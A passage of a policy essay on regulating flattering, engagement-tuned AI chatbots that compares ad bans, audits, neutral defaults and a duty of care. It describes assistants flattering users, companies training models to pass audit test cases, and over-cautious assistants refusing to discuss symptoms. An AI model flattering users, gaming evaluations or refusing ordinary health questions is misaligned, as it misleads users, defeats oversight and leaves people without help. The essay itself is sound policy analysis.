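A legislature could ban adverts in conversations about health or personal troubles, or stop companies from using those conversations to choose adverts. Utah already restricts advertising in mental health chatbots. Inspectors could easily check for adverts, but companies would still have a reason to tune assistants for engagement, because they want subscribers to return. A complete ban on adverts could also lead companies to worsen or withdraw the free version, and users who lost it would probably blame the legislature.

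Audits would deal with the cause more directly. An auditor could ask what a company rewards in training, which measurements decide a launch, and whether anyone tested for flattery. California will require independent audits of chatbots open to children. Users would hardly notice an audit, so few would demand repeal. But a company could stop counting return visits and still train on ratings that favour the same answers. Auditors would therefore also need to test the assistant's behaviour, perhaps with new cases like the Reddit disputes in Cheng's study. They would have to keep changing the cases so that companies couldn't train models to pass.

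Rules might require assistants to keep long-term memory off, or use a more neutral tone, until the user chooses otherwise. Such rules are easy to defend because users can still turn every feature back on. They would mainly affect people who never open the settings menu. The most attached users, who fought to keep GPT-4o, would restore the old behaviour the same day.

A duty of care would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and leave the details to regulators and courts. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law, takes a related approach by treating chatbots as products whose makers are responsible for injuries to adults as well as children. Such rules could cover harms nobody has thought of yet. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes several legal claims that people can already bring, including negligence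 and defective design. A new duty may therefore add less than it seems to. It could also make companies so cautious that their assistants refuse to discuss a worrying symptom, which would harm people who have no doctor to ask.

Audits look like the best of the four because they could pass and survive, and would produce the evidence needed to judge the others.

### The case for leaving adults alone

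Democracies rightly let adults choose flattering friends, horoscopes and newspapers that agree with them. An assistant's tone is also close to speech, and a government that can define flattery has some power over how hundreds of millions of people receive information. NetChoice, a technology trade group, adds that broad definitions cover tutoring tools and legal self-help applications that pose no plausible risk. The group has a commercial interest in this argument, but New York's definition supports it.

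The evidence of harm to adults is also thin. Most of it comes from single conversations or month-long trials, and the most serious cases are a tiny share of use. Competition can also work quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update after three days, before most legislatures could have introduced a bill.

OpenAI acted so quickly because the flattery was absurd and users could see it. Users are much less likely to notice milder flattery, which the participants in Cheng's experiment considered objective. Adult choice is therefore a strong argument against banning warmth, memory or personal opinions, but a weak one against audits, which would give adults information about the product that they can't get themselves.
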